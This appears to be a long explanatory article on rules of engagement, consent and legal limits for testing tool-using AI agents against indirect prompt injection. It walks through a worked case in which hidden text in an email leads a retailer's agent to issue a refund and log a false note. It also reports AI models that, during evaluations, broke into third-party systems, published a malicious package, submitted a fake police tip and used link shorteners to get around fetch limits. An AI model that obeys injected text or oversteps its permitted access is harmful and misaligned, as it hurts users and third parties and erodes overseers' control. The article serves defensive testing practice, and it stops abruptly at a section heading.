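# Rules of engagement for testing tool-using AI agents against indirect prompt injection

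## Indirect prompt injection and why a test of it needs written rules

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function such as reading mail, fetching a web page or issuing a refund. The attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and those instructions change what the agent does even though its user never typed them. Organisations that run agents can check for this weakness by letting testers attempt the attack. A successful attempt has the same effects as a real attack, such as sending a message or moving money out of an account. The testers and the organisation therefore need to agree in writing, before the first attempt, on what the test may affect and what happens if an attempt succeeds.

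### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only produces text. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, defines an agent as a system that takes a high-level task, uses a language model to decide on actions and then executes them. An ordinary program wrapped around the model executes the actions, working in a loop. It gives the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to call one of the tools. After a request, the program calls the tool, adds the result to the record and passes the whole record back to the model. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a clean starting state.

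Take an invented example. An online retailer has an agent that answers customer email, and the agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Who else it involves |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns unread customer emails | The ticketing company, the senders |
| search_customers | Looks up a customer's address and order history | The customers in the records |
| fetch_page | Downloads a web page, such as a courier's tracking page | The owner of the page |
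| save_note | Adds a note to a customer's ticket | The ticketing company |
| send_email | Sends a reply from the retailer's address | The recipient, the mail provider |
| issue_refund | Returns the price of an order to the buyer | The payment processor, the buyer |

One company hosts the model, and another runs the ticketing system, which holds the inbox and the notes. The retailer is the system owner, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and can authorise a test of it. The agent's user is a member of the support staff, who tells it each morning to answer the unread mail. The retailer's standing instructions allow a refund only when the customer's record shows that a parcel was returned or lost.

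### Why an email can redirect the agent

The standing instructions, the staff member's request and the customer's email all reach the model as text. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the developer's system prompt, which controls how the model behaves, and the user's prompt are joined together as strings when they go into the model. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) Tool results are added to the same text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore orders that turn up in the wrong part, but the model may still follow them. A conventional mail program never acts on the sentences in a message, whereas a language model is designed to act on sentences and has to infer from the text itself which ones to follow.

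In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The Institute's example is a user who tells a system to ignore its standing instructions, which forbid phishing emails, and write one. In an indirect injection, the attacker does not need access to the conversation. The attacker can put malicious instructions on a web page and get the system to summarise it, or plant them in documents that the system searches for answers. OWASP gives the example of a deceptive product review with a phishing link, which a model retrieves and includes in a recommendation to a shopper.

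The text that carries the instructions is the payload, and the route it takes to the agent is an injection channel. The retailer's inbox is the obvious channel. The search_customers tool is a less obvious one, because a buyer can type anything into an order's delivery instructions and the tool will return it later.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described and named indirect prompt injection in a 2023 paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, and demonstrated it on applications built around language models. Developers have since produced many defences, with mixed results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules), adapting their attacks to each one. They got past all twelve, and past most of them more than 90% of the time, although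 most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Few fraudsters will put that much effort into one shop, so these results don't predict how often malicious emails will work on the retailer's agent. They do show that a defence's own published figures are a poor reason to skip the test.

### One email, one refund

Suppose a customer bought a £140 coat, which arrived last week in perfect condition. She writes to ask how to wash it. Below her signature, in white text on a white background, she adds a fake notice from the retailer's returns desk. In it, she claims that the coat has been returned and the refund approved, and includes instructions to issue the refund now and not mention it in the reply.

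In the morning the staff member tells the agent to answer the unread mail. The model requests read_inbox, and the program adds the email's text to the record, including the paragraph hidden in white type. Next the model requests search_customers with the sender's address. The result shows one coat, delivered, with no return. The record now contains two conflicting accounts of the same order, one from the retailer's database and one from a stranger. In a run where the attack succeeds, the model acts on the stranger's account and requests issue_refund for £140. The program makes the call, the payment processor moves the money, and a confirmation comes back as a tool result. The model then requests send_email with sensible advice about washing wool, and save_note with a line saying that it answered a care question.

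Each call in this sequence has the right format and comes from an account with permission to make it, so nothing looks like a break-in. A customer may ask for a refund by email, and the agent should read the request and check it against the record. The injection works by getting the model to treat the customer's text as the retailer's decision. On another run with the same email, the model might rely on the database instead and only explain the washing instructions.

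Suppose the sender is a tester with a test order. The £140 still leaves the retailer's account, and the misleading note is still in another company's system.

### Rules of engagement in ordinary security testing

Security testers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own systems, which would be a crime in many countries without its permission. The two sides therefore write down what the testers may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008) defines these rules of engagement as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test".

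The three-page rules-of-engagement template in an appendix to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), usually called SP 800-115, is a common reference. It starts with the purpose of the test, its scope, the assumptions on both sides and the risks. It then covers logistics, including the names of everyone involved, the hours and location of the testing, the equipment, and some way to tell the testers' machines from the organisation's own.

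A part on communication gives the criteria for halting the test, the chain of people to call if a procedure damages the network or a real attacker appears during the test, and a process for letting the testers back in afterwards. The next part lists the targets by IP address or some other identifier, along with the template's "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone. The part on execution separates permitted from forbidden activities, including whether testers may install or modify files and what they must do with those files at the end. It also sets requirements for gathering, storing, sending and destroying test data. A signature page follows the part on reporting. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign it to confirm that they understand the boundaries.

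SP 800-115 also recommends that testers log what they do, step by step, so that the organisation can tell its own testers from genuine intruders. It lists testing on duplicates of production systems and testing outside business hours among the ways to reduce risk.

Most of this applies to agents with little change. The retailer needs names, hours, emergency contacts and signatures as much as any network owner does.

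### What changes when the target is an agent

The hard cases arise because the system under test performs the harmful act itself. In a penetration test, the tester runs the commands and can usually stop short of harm. Someone who finds an unprotected payments server, for example, can take a screenshot and leave. In an injection test, the tester sends an email and waits. The agent takes any action that follows, using the retailer's credentials, at a moment the tester doesn't choose. An exclude list binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't restrain the agent. The tester's activity log has a similar gap, because it would show one email, while the refund would appear in the payment records as ordinary business. So the limits have to be built into the tools and their permissions as well as written down. In an example from OWASP, the Microsoft Copilot exploits released at the Black Hat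 security conference in 2024 mostly took advantage of weak search permissions around the model rather than weaknesses in the model itself.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. OWASP notes that a prompt that fails at first may succeed when repeated, and suggests trying each one several times. In its example, a prompt succeeds after 15 attempts, and testers should flag it as potentially vulnerable. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an attack that fails during the test may succeed in live operation, and vice versa. It advises testers to set the criteria for success, choose the number of attempts to match, and log the conditions.

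Repeating an attack is good statistical practice, but when the agent has tools, each repetition repeats the consequences too. If a payload works one time in twenty, a single attempt will probably miss it. A hundred attempts will find it, but they will also issue five refunds on average and send up to a hundred emails to whoever is at the other end. Testers also can't rehearse the attack once, see nothing happen and conclude that it is harmless to run on the live system. The penetration tester's habit of exploiting a flaw just once to confirm it doesn't work well here.

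A test may also reach systems the retailer doesn't own. The model in such a system often runs at another organisation, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, and a well-tested model does not make the system around it secure. The Institute concludes that red teaming should cover the whole system. That seems right, but for the retailer it means sending hostile text through companies that haven't agreed to the test. Each is a third party, meaning someone other than the system owner or tester whose systems, accounts or data the test could touch. The model's host might mistake the payloads for abuse and suspend the retailer's account. The ticketing company will store them, and if it runs its own AI summariser over customers' notes, the payload will reach a second model that nobody meant to test. The retailer can't consent to any of this on their behalf. Some companies publish safe-harbour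 or bounty terms for outside testers, but those cover only the tests they describe. Simulated tools avoid much of this difficulty but make the test somewhat less realistic.

Apart from any concern about damage, a test needs written rules because without them nobody can tell what its results mean, as the AI Research Center argues in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*. If the tested version differs from the one in use, or if the testers had the tools switched off, a spectacular failure is only an anecdote. A clean result is worse, because people may take it for evidence of safety. For the retailer, a week of attacks with issue_refund disabled would establish very little about refunds.

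The Center's approach is to fix the target, the testers' authority, the safety boundary and the standard of evidence, and to leave the testers free within those limits. It accepts that detailed rules can limit what a test finds. Real attackers follow no rules, and if the document dictates every prompt, the testers will find only what its drafters already had in mind. The approach works fairly well for prompt injection because the ingenuity goes into the wording of the payload. The retailer can leave that wording open while being strict about which inbox receives the payload and which bank account the refund can reach.

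### What published guidance covers

Several organisations have published guidance on red teaming AI systems since the start of 2025, and none disputes the need for rules. OWASP calls rules of engagement "the cornerstone of safe and effective testing" and asks for a scope that states which models and systems the team will test, which kinds of test it will run, and what is off limits. It lists 18 topics for the rules to address, in three groups. The operational group includes test environment requirements, escalation and emergency procedures. The safety controls group includes data handling, output monitoring, rollback capabilities and "necessary permissions from stakeholders". The ethical boundaries group includes privacy and regulatory compliance.

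The list consists of headings with no text underneath. OWASP tells readers to follow existing standards for authorisation, logging and data disposal. Its appendix on agents is somewhat more detailed, but it covers how to attack them. To test for hijacking of an agent's authority, for instance, it suggests injecting malicious commands, simulating spoofed control signals and checking that revoked permissions are gone. It leaves the full treatment to a separate document.

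OWASP has since produced a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. Version 1.0, listed among the new publications on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page, has an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, reported in July that it was open for public comment, so its contents may still change. By NeuralTrust's account, teams set the rules of engagement in the first phase, planning and scoping, along with the objectives and the mix of skills. Reconnaissance and attacks come later, as does a phase that examines whether a compromise can outlast a single session by corrupting the agent's memory or tools. This order is sensible because even reconnaissance sends text to a live model, which a tester shouldn't do before someone has agreed to it.

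The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is specifically about agents. The Alliance, an industry non-profit, describes it as a framework for testing agents for problems such as permission escalation, memory manipulation and flaws in how they coordinate, with requirements, practical steps and example prompts. A team could use it to decide what to try on the retailer's agent, but what the team is allowed to try is a separate decision.

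The Japan AI Safety Institute sets out a 15-step process in which preparing the environment is the fourth step and confirming the escalation flow is the fifth, both before any attack. It distinguishes between testing in live operation, in a staging environment under similar conditions, and in development. For conventional security red teaming, it refers readers to SP 800-115, whose three-page template from 2008 identifies targets by IP address.

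*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* gives the most specific list of additions for AI. The AI Research Center wants the document to record the model or application version, its guardrails, connected tools, retrieval sources and memory state, the user's role, and the sampling settings, which control how much the output varies. The document should also state explicitly whether testers may interact with production services, use third-party tools, create accounts, change permissions or exceed normal rate limits. It must name someone with the authority to stop the test, and testers must know in advance whether they may keep exploring a severe finding or have to preserve the evidence and wait.

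These are the right questions, but they are general, and much depends on how the retailer answers them for six particular tools. "Necessary permissions from stakeholders" doesn't specify whether the ticketing company is a stakeholder, or whether its silence counts as permission. The template's signature page requires signatures only from the test team's leader and the retailer's management. "Rollback capabilities" might cover a refund if the money went to an account the testers control, but it can't cover an email that a customer has already opened. "Emergency procedures" doesn't specify who can switch off issue_refund at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, so the retailer has to find out.

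## Who has to authorise the test

The two signatures on NIST's template won't be enough for the retailer's agent, because handling a single hostile email can involve systems owned by half a dozen companies. Whoever drafts the rules can identify those companies by tracing one injected instruction from the content that carries it to the last thing it changes, and listing who owns each system along the way.

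### Following one instruction to its last effect

In a more elaborate version of the coat email, the hidden notice still contains the claim that the coat has come back, now with instructions to confirm the return on a courier's tracking page, issue the refund, record the return on the ticket and send a copy of the customer's record to an address that supposedly belongs to the returns desk. An agent that followed these instructions would use all six tools.

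A tester sends the email from an account with a mail company, which has its own terms of use. It arrives in the retailer's inbox on the ticketing company's servers, where the program that runs the agent loop collects it. If the retailer rents the server for that program, a cloud host also has the payload on its machines and perhaps in its logs. The program then sends the text to the company that hosts the model, which may scan incoming text for signs of abuse. Including the retailer and the cloud host, five organisations have then handled the payload before the agent acts on it.

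The agent's tool calls also affect people and systems. The search_customers tool reads the retailer's own database, but the records describe real people unless the payload directs the agent to a test customer. The fetch_page tool sends a request to whoever owns the tracking page. The issue_refund tool calls the payment processor, which passes the money to the bank that issued the buyer's card. The send_email tool sends a customer's record to the mail provider, which passes it to the recipient's provider and then the recipient. The save_note tool writes the attacker's version of events into the ticketing system.

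The last effect can be hard to find. Support staff may act on the false note weeks or months later, when they read the old ticket or an AI summary of it. The chain ends where no person or program will act on the result again, which for the refund is the buyer's bank balance.

A second pass should allow for an agent that doesn't follow the injected instruction exactly. It might look up the wrong customer or send the record to the wrong address. Since search_customers can return anyone in the database and send_email can write to anyone, the test could affect any of the retailer's customers. The list therefore needs to cover everything each tool can reach with its current permissions, whatever the payload's author intended.

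No retailer can get consent from every party on the list, so where a party hasn't agreed, the testers must change the set-up so that the test can't reach it. For example, they might replace issue_refund with a stub, a stand-in that records the call and returns a plausible answer without moving any money. Some vendors give their agreement in published terms that let customers test their own installations without asking, but an unanswered email to a vendor's support desk doesn't count as agreement.

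### Why the retailer's signature covers only its own systems

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data in any computer, if they know the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control it and lacks the consent of anyone who does. The retailer controls access to its customer database, so it can let testers in. It doesn't control access to the ticketing company's servers, and its permission to use them for customer support doesn't include the power to invite other people to attack them.

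Acting through an AI agent probably doesn't protect the tester from liability. The Act has a separate offence for unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing it, and its definition of an unauthorised act extends to a person who causes the act. A tester whose payload told the agent to save ten thousand notes would have trouble blaming the agent if the notes impaired the ticketing system.

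However, there is a decent argument that a false note about a coat is no crime. Strangers email the retailer all day, the ticketing company expects it, and the agent saves notes through an account with permission to save them. On this view, the worst the ticketing company can do is complain that the retailer broke its contract. That seems right for most of the payloads that a test of this agent would use, but the argument is weaker for payloads designed to do more, and testers can't always predict how far the effects of a successful one will reach.

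The offence depends on knowledge, so a tester who honestly believed that the retailer owned the ticketing system would have a defence, but the consent list removes it. If the ticketing company's row is still blank when the attacks start, that is evidence that the testers knew the company had not agreed, so an unfinished list may leave them in a worse legal position than no list.

A contract between the retailer and the testers can't replace the ticketing company's consent either. The retailer can promise to cover the testers' costs if the ticketing company sues them, but a prosecutor can ignore that promise.

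In 2026, two AI developers' security evaluations of their own models led to breaches of other companies' systems. OpenAI's models got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other third-party systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The developers had every right to test their own models, but the companies whose systems were breached had not agreed to the tests. These were not injection tests, and the retailer's agent is far less capable of hacking, but the retailer's authority would likewise not extend to other companies' systems.

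### Contracts, bounty programmes and safe harbours

The most specific form of permission is a contract for a commissioned test, in which the retailer and the firm it hires agree on the tools, hours and accounts. The contract binds only those two, so each vendor must consent separately, which it can do in a short letter agreeing to a named part of the test.

A standing bounty programme instead authorises anyone who follows its published terms to test, and the company pays for some of the flaws they report. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside an older programme for conventional security bugs. The new programme explicitly covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and gets it to take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The eligible agents include OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT Agent, and the attack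 has to work at least half the time. Researchers may also report other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme runs on Bugcrowd under the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions, and also accepts flaws in the connectors that link OpenAI's products to other services. Rewards go up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion.

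Many agents reach outside tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI requires any testing of MCP risks to comply with third parties' terms of service, which it has no power to waive. If a researcher plants a payload in a shared document and has ChatGPT Agent read it over an MCP connection, OpenAI's permission covers the agent but not the service that stores the document. That service's terms may forbid hostile content, so the researcher has to check them too.

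The programme wouldn't help the retailer even if its agent ran on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI is inviting people to attack its own products, and the refund tool belongs to the retailer.

Other companies' terms are harder to apply to injection tests. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists, and tells them to avoid harm such as exfiltrating or deleting data. IBM's safe harbour excludes tests that compromise or exfiltrate data, as well as social engineering such as phishing. But the obvious way to prove that an injection worked is to show the agent sending out data it should have kept. A fake notice from a returns desk is also close to phishing, except that it deceives a model. IBM presumably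 had human victims in mind, but a tester would be wise to ask before relying on that.

A safe harbour statement is narrower than an invitation. The organisation declares that it regards good-faith research on its systems as authorised and won't take legal action over it. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bounty policy as authorised under US anti-hacking and copyright law, and grants a limited exemption from its own site policies. In early 2025, no major developer of foundation models had comprehensive protections for outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

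On 20 January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard text to fill the gap. Organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised. They promise not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The text applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

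According to HackerOne's documentation, an organisation can't withdraw the protection retroactively and shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice. HackerOne also tells researchers to ask before they do anything borderline. However, adopting the commitment doesn't change which systems a programme covers. If an organisation displays the badge but doesn't list its agent in the programme's scope, it hasn't invited anyone to attack that agent.

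Of these terms, only the promise to support researchers deals with third parties, and it takes effect once a third party has made a claim. The ticketing company could still sue a tester whom the retailer had promised not to sue. HackerOne's announcement doesn't specify whether support means paying a lawyer or writing a letter.

The retailer should sign a contract, because it has only one agent to test, wants to decide the hours and the sums of money, and doesn't want strangers planting refund instructions in a live inbox. Bounties and safe harbours matter to it mainly as evidence of what its vendors have already agreed to, and a vendor's bounty terms may cover part of the chain.

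### The law where consent is missing

Good faith gives testers some protection in the United States, where the main hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). In May 2022 the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under it. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, a condition that HackerOne's definition repeats. Prosecutors will also decline most cases in which a person has merely exceeded what a contract allows, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). That should reassure a tester who has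 overlooked a line in a vendor's terms of service.

The policy shouldn't reassure them too much. A defendant can't use it as a defence in court, and it doesn't protect them from private lawsuits, as Krebs On Security (2022) pointed out in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* soon after the policy appeared. A ticketing company with a polluted database is more likely to consult its lawyers than to contact the FBI.

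HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on AI, but the department had issued none by the time HackerOne launched its safe harbour in January 2026. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the existing language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". This doubt matters most for studies of bias or harmful output, which may not obviously count as looking for a security flaw. An injection that moves money or leaks records is a security flaw on any ordinary reading, so testing for one probably carries less legal risk.

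British law has no equivalent. The official text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, up to date to 10 September 2026, contains no defence for researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence in December 2025. In February 2026, MPs withdrew two proposed clauses on reviewing the Act after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The King's Speech on 13 May 2026 included reform in a planned National Security Bill, and in July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the bill as forthcoming.

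The planned defence would do little for injection testing, if the people who briefed the press described it accurately. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. An injection tester would therefore have to stop after the first successful attack. Researchers would also have to be British nationals, carry out the tests personally, and hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector have. The proposal left open what happens when an AI system does the work. The Home Office replied that it was still refining its plans, so the final version could be broader.

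In the meantime, researchers depend on prosecutors' judgement. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. That may well be true, but it is hard to get insurance on that basis. Some countries have gone further, including Portugal, which changed its law in 2025 to protect good-faith work even without explicit permission, on conditions that include reporting flaws immediately and avoiding harmful actions, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). A retailer with vendors in several countries could face several versions of these rules, which is one more reason to get consent rather than depend on a legal defence.

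Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported the idea. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* attributes the refusal to a finding by the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, that the researchers' difficulties came from third parties' control of online platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks.

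Her reasoning matters more to the retailer than the refusal does. Sending an email to an inbox doesn't bypass an access control, so section 1201 will seldom apply to an injection test. The retailer does have to worry about a platform's control of its account, because the model host can suspend it and a copyright exemption wouldn't prevent that.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office grouped the new proposals for the next round into ten classes on 28 October 2026 and opened a comment period that runs until March 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions for the three years from October 2027.

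### What the authorisation has to contain

Because the test's legality depends on consent, the document recording that consent has to state precisely who gave it and for what. The signatories need authority over everything the test will touch. The retailer's head of customer support can probably approve an attack on the inbox, but not one on the account that pays refunds, so someone from finance should sign as well. A vendor's account manager may agree to the test without having the authority to bind the vendor.

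The permission has a start date and an end date. Without an end date, an agent could act months later on a payload that a tester forgot in an old ticket, and nobody would be sure whether the incident was still part of the test.

Test identities are the sending addresses, customer names, order numbers, payment cards and model account that the testers will use. With them, the ticketing company and the model host can tell the test from a real attack, and the retailer can find the effects afterwards. A payload labelled as a test may change how the model responds, so the identifying details should go in a list that the vendors hold and the agent never reads.

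Liability terms set out who pays if the agent refunds a real customer or emails the wrong person. A sensible split makes the retailer responsible for the results of testing within the rules, and the testing firm responsible for what its staff do outside them. The testing firm will want this in writing, because an agent can cause a loss even when every tester follows the rules.

The emergency contact must be able to switch off a tool without having to call an engineer for the password, and must have a deputy for nights and weekends. Both sides should try the phone number before the testers send the first payload.

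Permission can also become outdated when the system changes. If the retailer adds a tool, or a vendor starts running its own AI model over the retailer's tickets, there is usually a new owner whose consent the retailer needs. A new model version doesn't add an owner, but the retailer's managers need to approve the test again because the new version may behave differently from the one whose risks they accepted. Their approval is enough unless the model host consented only to a particular version. The managers also need to approve the test again if an existing tool gets wider permissions, such as a higher refund limit, and that is enough unless a vendor had agreed to the old limit.

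For the retailer's agent, the authorisation could read as follows.

1. The retailer's operations director and finance director, and the testing firm's lead, authorise this test by signing below. Each confirms that they have the power to bind their organisation.
2. The permission runs from 2 to 13 November 2026, on weekdays between 09:00 and 17:00 UK time. Testers send no payloads outside those hours, and remove any that remain by the last day.
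3. Testers use only the email addresses, test customers, orders, payment cards and model account in the attached list. The retailer gives each consenting vendor the entries that concern it.
4. The permission covers the retailer's own systems, and those of a third party only to the extent that the consent table records its agreement. Silence is not agreement.
5. The retailer bears losses from testing within these rules. The testing firm bears losses from its staff's acts outside them. Neither promise limits the rights of a third party.
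6. The on-call operations manager, or her deputy, can disable issue_refund and send_email at any hour. The testers and the retailer check both phone numbers before the first run.
7. Testing pauses until the affected parties consent again if the retailer adds a tool, widens a tool's permissions, changes the model version or changes a vendor, or if a vendor starts to process test content in a new way.

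The consent table goes with the clauses. Its last column gives the arrangement that applies until the permission is on file.

| Party | Its part in the test | Permission needed | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Owns the agent, the customer database and the refund account | Signatures of the operations and finance directors | No testing |
| Model host | Receives every payload as input to the model | Published terms that allow the test, or written consent naming the test account | No payloads go to its model |
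| Cloud host | Runs the agent's program and may log payloads | Published testing terms, with a dated copy on file, or written consent | The program runs on the retailer's own machine |
| Ticketing company | Stores payloads and notes | Written consent, covering any AI features that read tickets | Stubs replace read_inbox and save_note |
| Mail providers, including the testers' own | Carry payloads and the agent's replies | Terms that allow the test, or written consent | Testers place payloads directly in a test inbox, and a stub replaces send_email |
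| Payment processor | Receives refund requests | Written consent naming the test cards | A stub replaces issue_refund |
| Owners of web pages | Receive requests from fetch_page | Written consent, except for pages that the testers host themselves | The agent can reach only the testers' pages |
| Customers and other recipients | Could have their records exposed, or receive emails and refunds | Consent from each person, which is impractical for a whole customer base | The agent can reach only test customers and test addresses |
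| Support staff | Start the agent and may read false notes | Agreement of the head of support, and notice to the staff on shift | Testers start the runs, and staff don't work from test tickets |

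## Defining what may be attacked

The consent table records which owners have agreed to the test, but the testers also need to know what they may touch. An injection test needs three lists of targets, rather than the one that a penetration test usually needs, because the agent reads the testers' text in one place and acts in another. A planting list gives the places where testers may put payloads, such as a particular inbox. A reader list gives the agents and accounts that may read those payloads. An action list gives everything a hijacked agent may look up or change, such as the orders it may refund.

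### Why the action list is the hardest to keep to

A test can comply with the planting and reader lists but still violate the action list. Suppose a tester sends the coat email to the listed test inbox, and only the listed agent reads it. The email tells the agent to confirm the return on the courier's tracking page. The testers have built an imitation of that page, but their server is down. The retailer made the test order by copying a real one, so the order history still contains a link to the real courier. The agent opens that link, and the courier's system treats the visit as confirmation that a parcel is on its way back, which changes a record at a company that never agreed to take part in the test.

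Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases from tasks in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later. Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal. The department agreed that its safeguards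 had limited the impact, but called the delay unacceptable.

A list of forbidden actions, like the one in Haiku's instructions, covers only what its writers thought of. The lists for an injection test should instead name what testers may attack, and anything not listed should be out of scope.

### Exact identifiers

A scope entry such as "the ticketing system" is too broad, because the ticketing company probably runs the same system for thousands of other shops. The entry should give the number of the shop's tenant, which is the separate area that holds only that shop's data. Entries for inboxes should give full addresses, and entries for refunds should give order numbers and payment cards.

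A web entry should give one exact host name, because a company's other subdomains may belong to different departments or outside suppliers. It should also cover only the pages on that host, since a link can forward the agent to another one. Several of the models in Anthropic's October report used link-shortening services to get around limits in their fetch tools. If the retailer put such a service on the action list, it would in effect be listing every site the service can forward to.

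Address ranges can go out of date quickly. When a company gives up an address at a cloud host, another customer may soon get it, and the neighbouring addresses often belong to unrelated customers. On each day of the test, someone at the retailer should confirm that the company still holds every listed address.

Such narrow lists make the test somewhat less realistic. A real fraudster could try to get the agent to refund any order in the database, while the testers will only see it refund a few test orders. This probably matters little, because a well-made test order looks the same to the model as a real one.

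### Anthropic's three incidents

When Claude models breached outside systems in the cases mentioned earlier, their prompts set no limits on where they could look. Those were evaluations of hacking capability, not injection tests. The model's assigned task was to break into a computer, and nobody had planted instructions for it to find.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of the incidents. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluators invent a scenario, hide secret information on another machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. The exercises ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and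 neither company knew.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each directly affecting a different organisation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place |
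| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review, finds signs of internet access and halts all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

Four of the six runs affected the same company. For the exercise, Irregular had invented a business whose name matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a follow-up published on 9 September, adds that in one run the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's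 account.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked the company's credentials, which Claude used to get into a live database. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way into treating the registry as simulated.

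In the remaining run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic later found that the target had disappeared because the environment was set to shut it down after 24 hours.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after an unrelated event. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was also concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

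The September follow-up corrected the July account by adding a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's systems. The first review had missed some of the transcripts, and a wider search of roughly 481 million found no other case as severe.

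Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless about possible harm. This is still largely Anthropic's account of its own tests, although METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

### What carries over to an injection test

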